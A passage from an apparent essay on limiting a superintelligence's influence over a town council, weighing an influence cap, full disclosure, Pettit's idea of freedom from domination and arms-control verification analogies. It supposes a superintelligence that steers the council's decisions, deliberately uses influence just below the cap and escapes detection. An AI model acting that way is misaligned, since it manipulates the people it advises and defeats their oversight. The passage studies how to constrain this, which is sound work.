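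Requiring full disclosure instead of a limit would keep the benefits of advice and respect people's right to make up their own minds. Its value depends on what the superintelligence must disclose. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the judge knew the prosecutor's methods and still convicted twice as many defendants as were guilty. A superintelligence that published only its methods and interests could keep steering the council this way. Publishing everything it knew that was relevant to the decision would leave it less room to steer, but few people could read it all. Disclosure also would not reduce the fear that makes a council drop a tax.

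Freedom from domination is the most demanding of these standards. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if somebody else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Oberman's definition of a person's power expresses the same idea mathematically.

This standard covers influence that a cap misses, including the dropped tax. It also makes enforcement the important feature of the cap. If the superintelligence keeps below 60% only because it chooses to, it still dominates the town, and would even at 51% or zero. The town is freer if it can enforce the limit, even at 60%. But a superintelligence that people could not control would dominate them however well it behaved, so the standard may be a reason not to build one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* reaches a similar conclusion from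 the risk of conflict, arguing that people should not build superintelligent agents unless they can first make them safe by design. If a superintelligence already exists, Pettit's standard gives the town no way to choose between 60% and 51%, but it does give the town a reason to spend money on the warehouse.

### Does a tolerated amount become a licence?

A cap might encourage the influence it was meant to contain. Once the parties agree that 60% is acceptable, the superintelligence has no reason to stop at 55%, and people who complain about 59% will be told that it is within the rules. Critics of arms control made a related complaint. The Heritage Foundation's Cold War paper *The Verification Issue* attacks the assumption that violations were irrelevant if the secret advantage was insignificant. It states that Soviet violations continued and were often militarily significant, citing a new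 missile, the SS-25, which it calls a breach of the SALT II treaty.

That example is weaker evidence against tolerance than it seems. If the missile was a significant violation, the American standard called for a response, so the failure was in not responding. The paper was also part of a political dispute. According to the foreword to Krass's book, disagreements about verification often hide disagreements about whether arms control is desirable.

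A better reply is that a compact can tolerate an amount of influence without permitting anyone to use it. Food law can accept traces of insects in flour and still forbid a miller to add them. The compact could likewise ban intended steering of any size and use the cap to let the town respond above 60% without proving intent. A superintelligence that deliberately used the last few points below the cap would then be in breach, and the town could penalise it if its records ever showed this.

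The town would rarely catch deliberate steering below the cap, so a superintelligence willing to break the ban would have much of the freedom that critics fear. The town can reduce how much influence that freedom allows by lowering the cap whenever a cheap measure, such as a larger warehouse, removes the need to tolerate so much.
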